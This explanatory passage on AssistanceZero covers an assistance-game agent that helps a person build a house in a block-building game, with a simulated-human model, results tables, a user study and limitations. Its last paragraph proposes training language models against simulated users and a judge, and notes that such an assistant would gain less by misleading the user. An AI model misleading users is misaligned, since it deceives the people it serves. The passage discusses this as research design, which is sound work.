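The history h′ includes the person's predicted moves, so the assistant's estimate of the plan changes during the simulation. The assistant can therefore dig the foundation now, since that requires little knowledge of the plan, and leave the decorations until the person has revealed more of it. Perrault and Boutilier's heating controller could not plan like this, because it chose its actions as if no more answers would come. AssistanceZero still uses separate parts of its network to predict the plan and to choose moves, but it does both throughout the game.

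Training required a simulated person, so the researchers recorded 18 games by five people and compared several ways of imitating them. Simulations that only maximised reward built much faster than people, while those that only copied people's moves built too slowly. A simulation that combined imitation with planning completed 44% of a house in five minutes, close to real people's 42%.

They then compared assistants that worked with this simulated person:

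| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Trained to predict a builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on an expert assistant's moves | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In an earlier test with a different simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. After training, it did equally well in that test without the search, using only the network's suggested moves.

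In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, often removing similar blocks after a person had removed one or two wrong ones.

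The study shows that an assistant can learn and act together in a much larger problem than earlier work had attempted. It does not show that this is better than asking first, because none of the assistants could ask a question. Even PPO could have built the house if the person had been able to hand over the plan. The comparison also left out full RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left. Guessing was also less risky for the assistant than it would be for an agent deleting files, because a misplaced block is easy to remove.

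Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge the result against the task description at the end of the conversation. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than the rating of a single reply. It would also gain less by misleading the user, since the judge would know the real task. But the assistant would learn which questions work on simulated users, and real users may be less patient or less sure of what they want.
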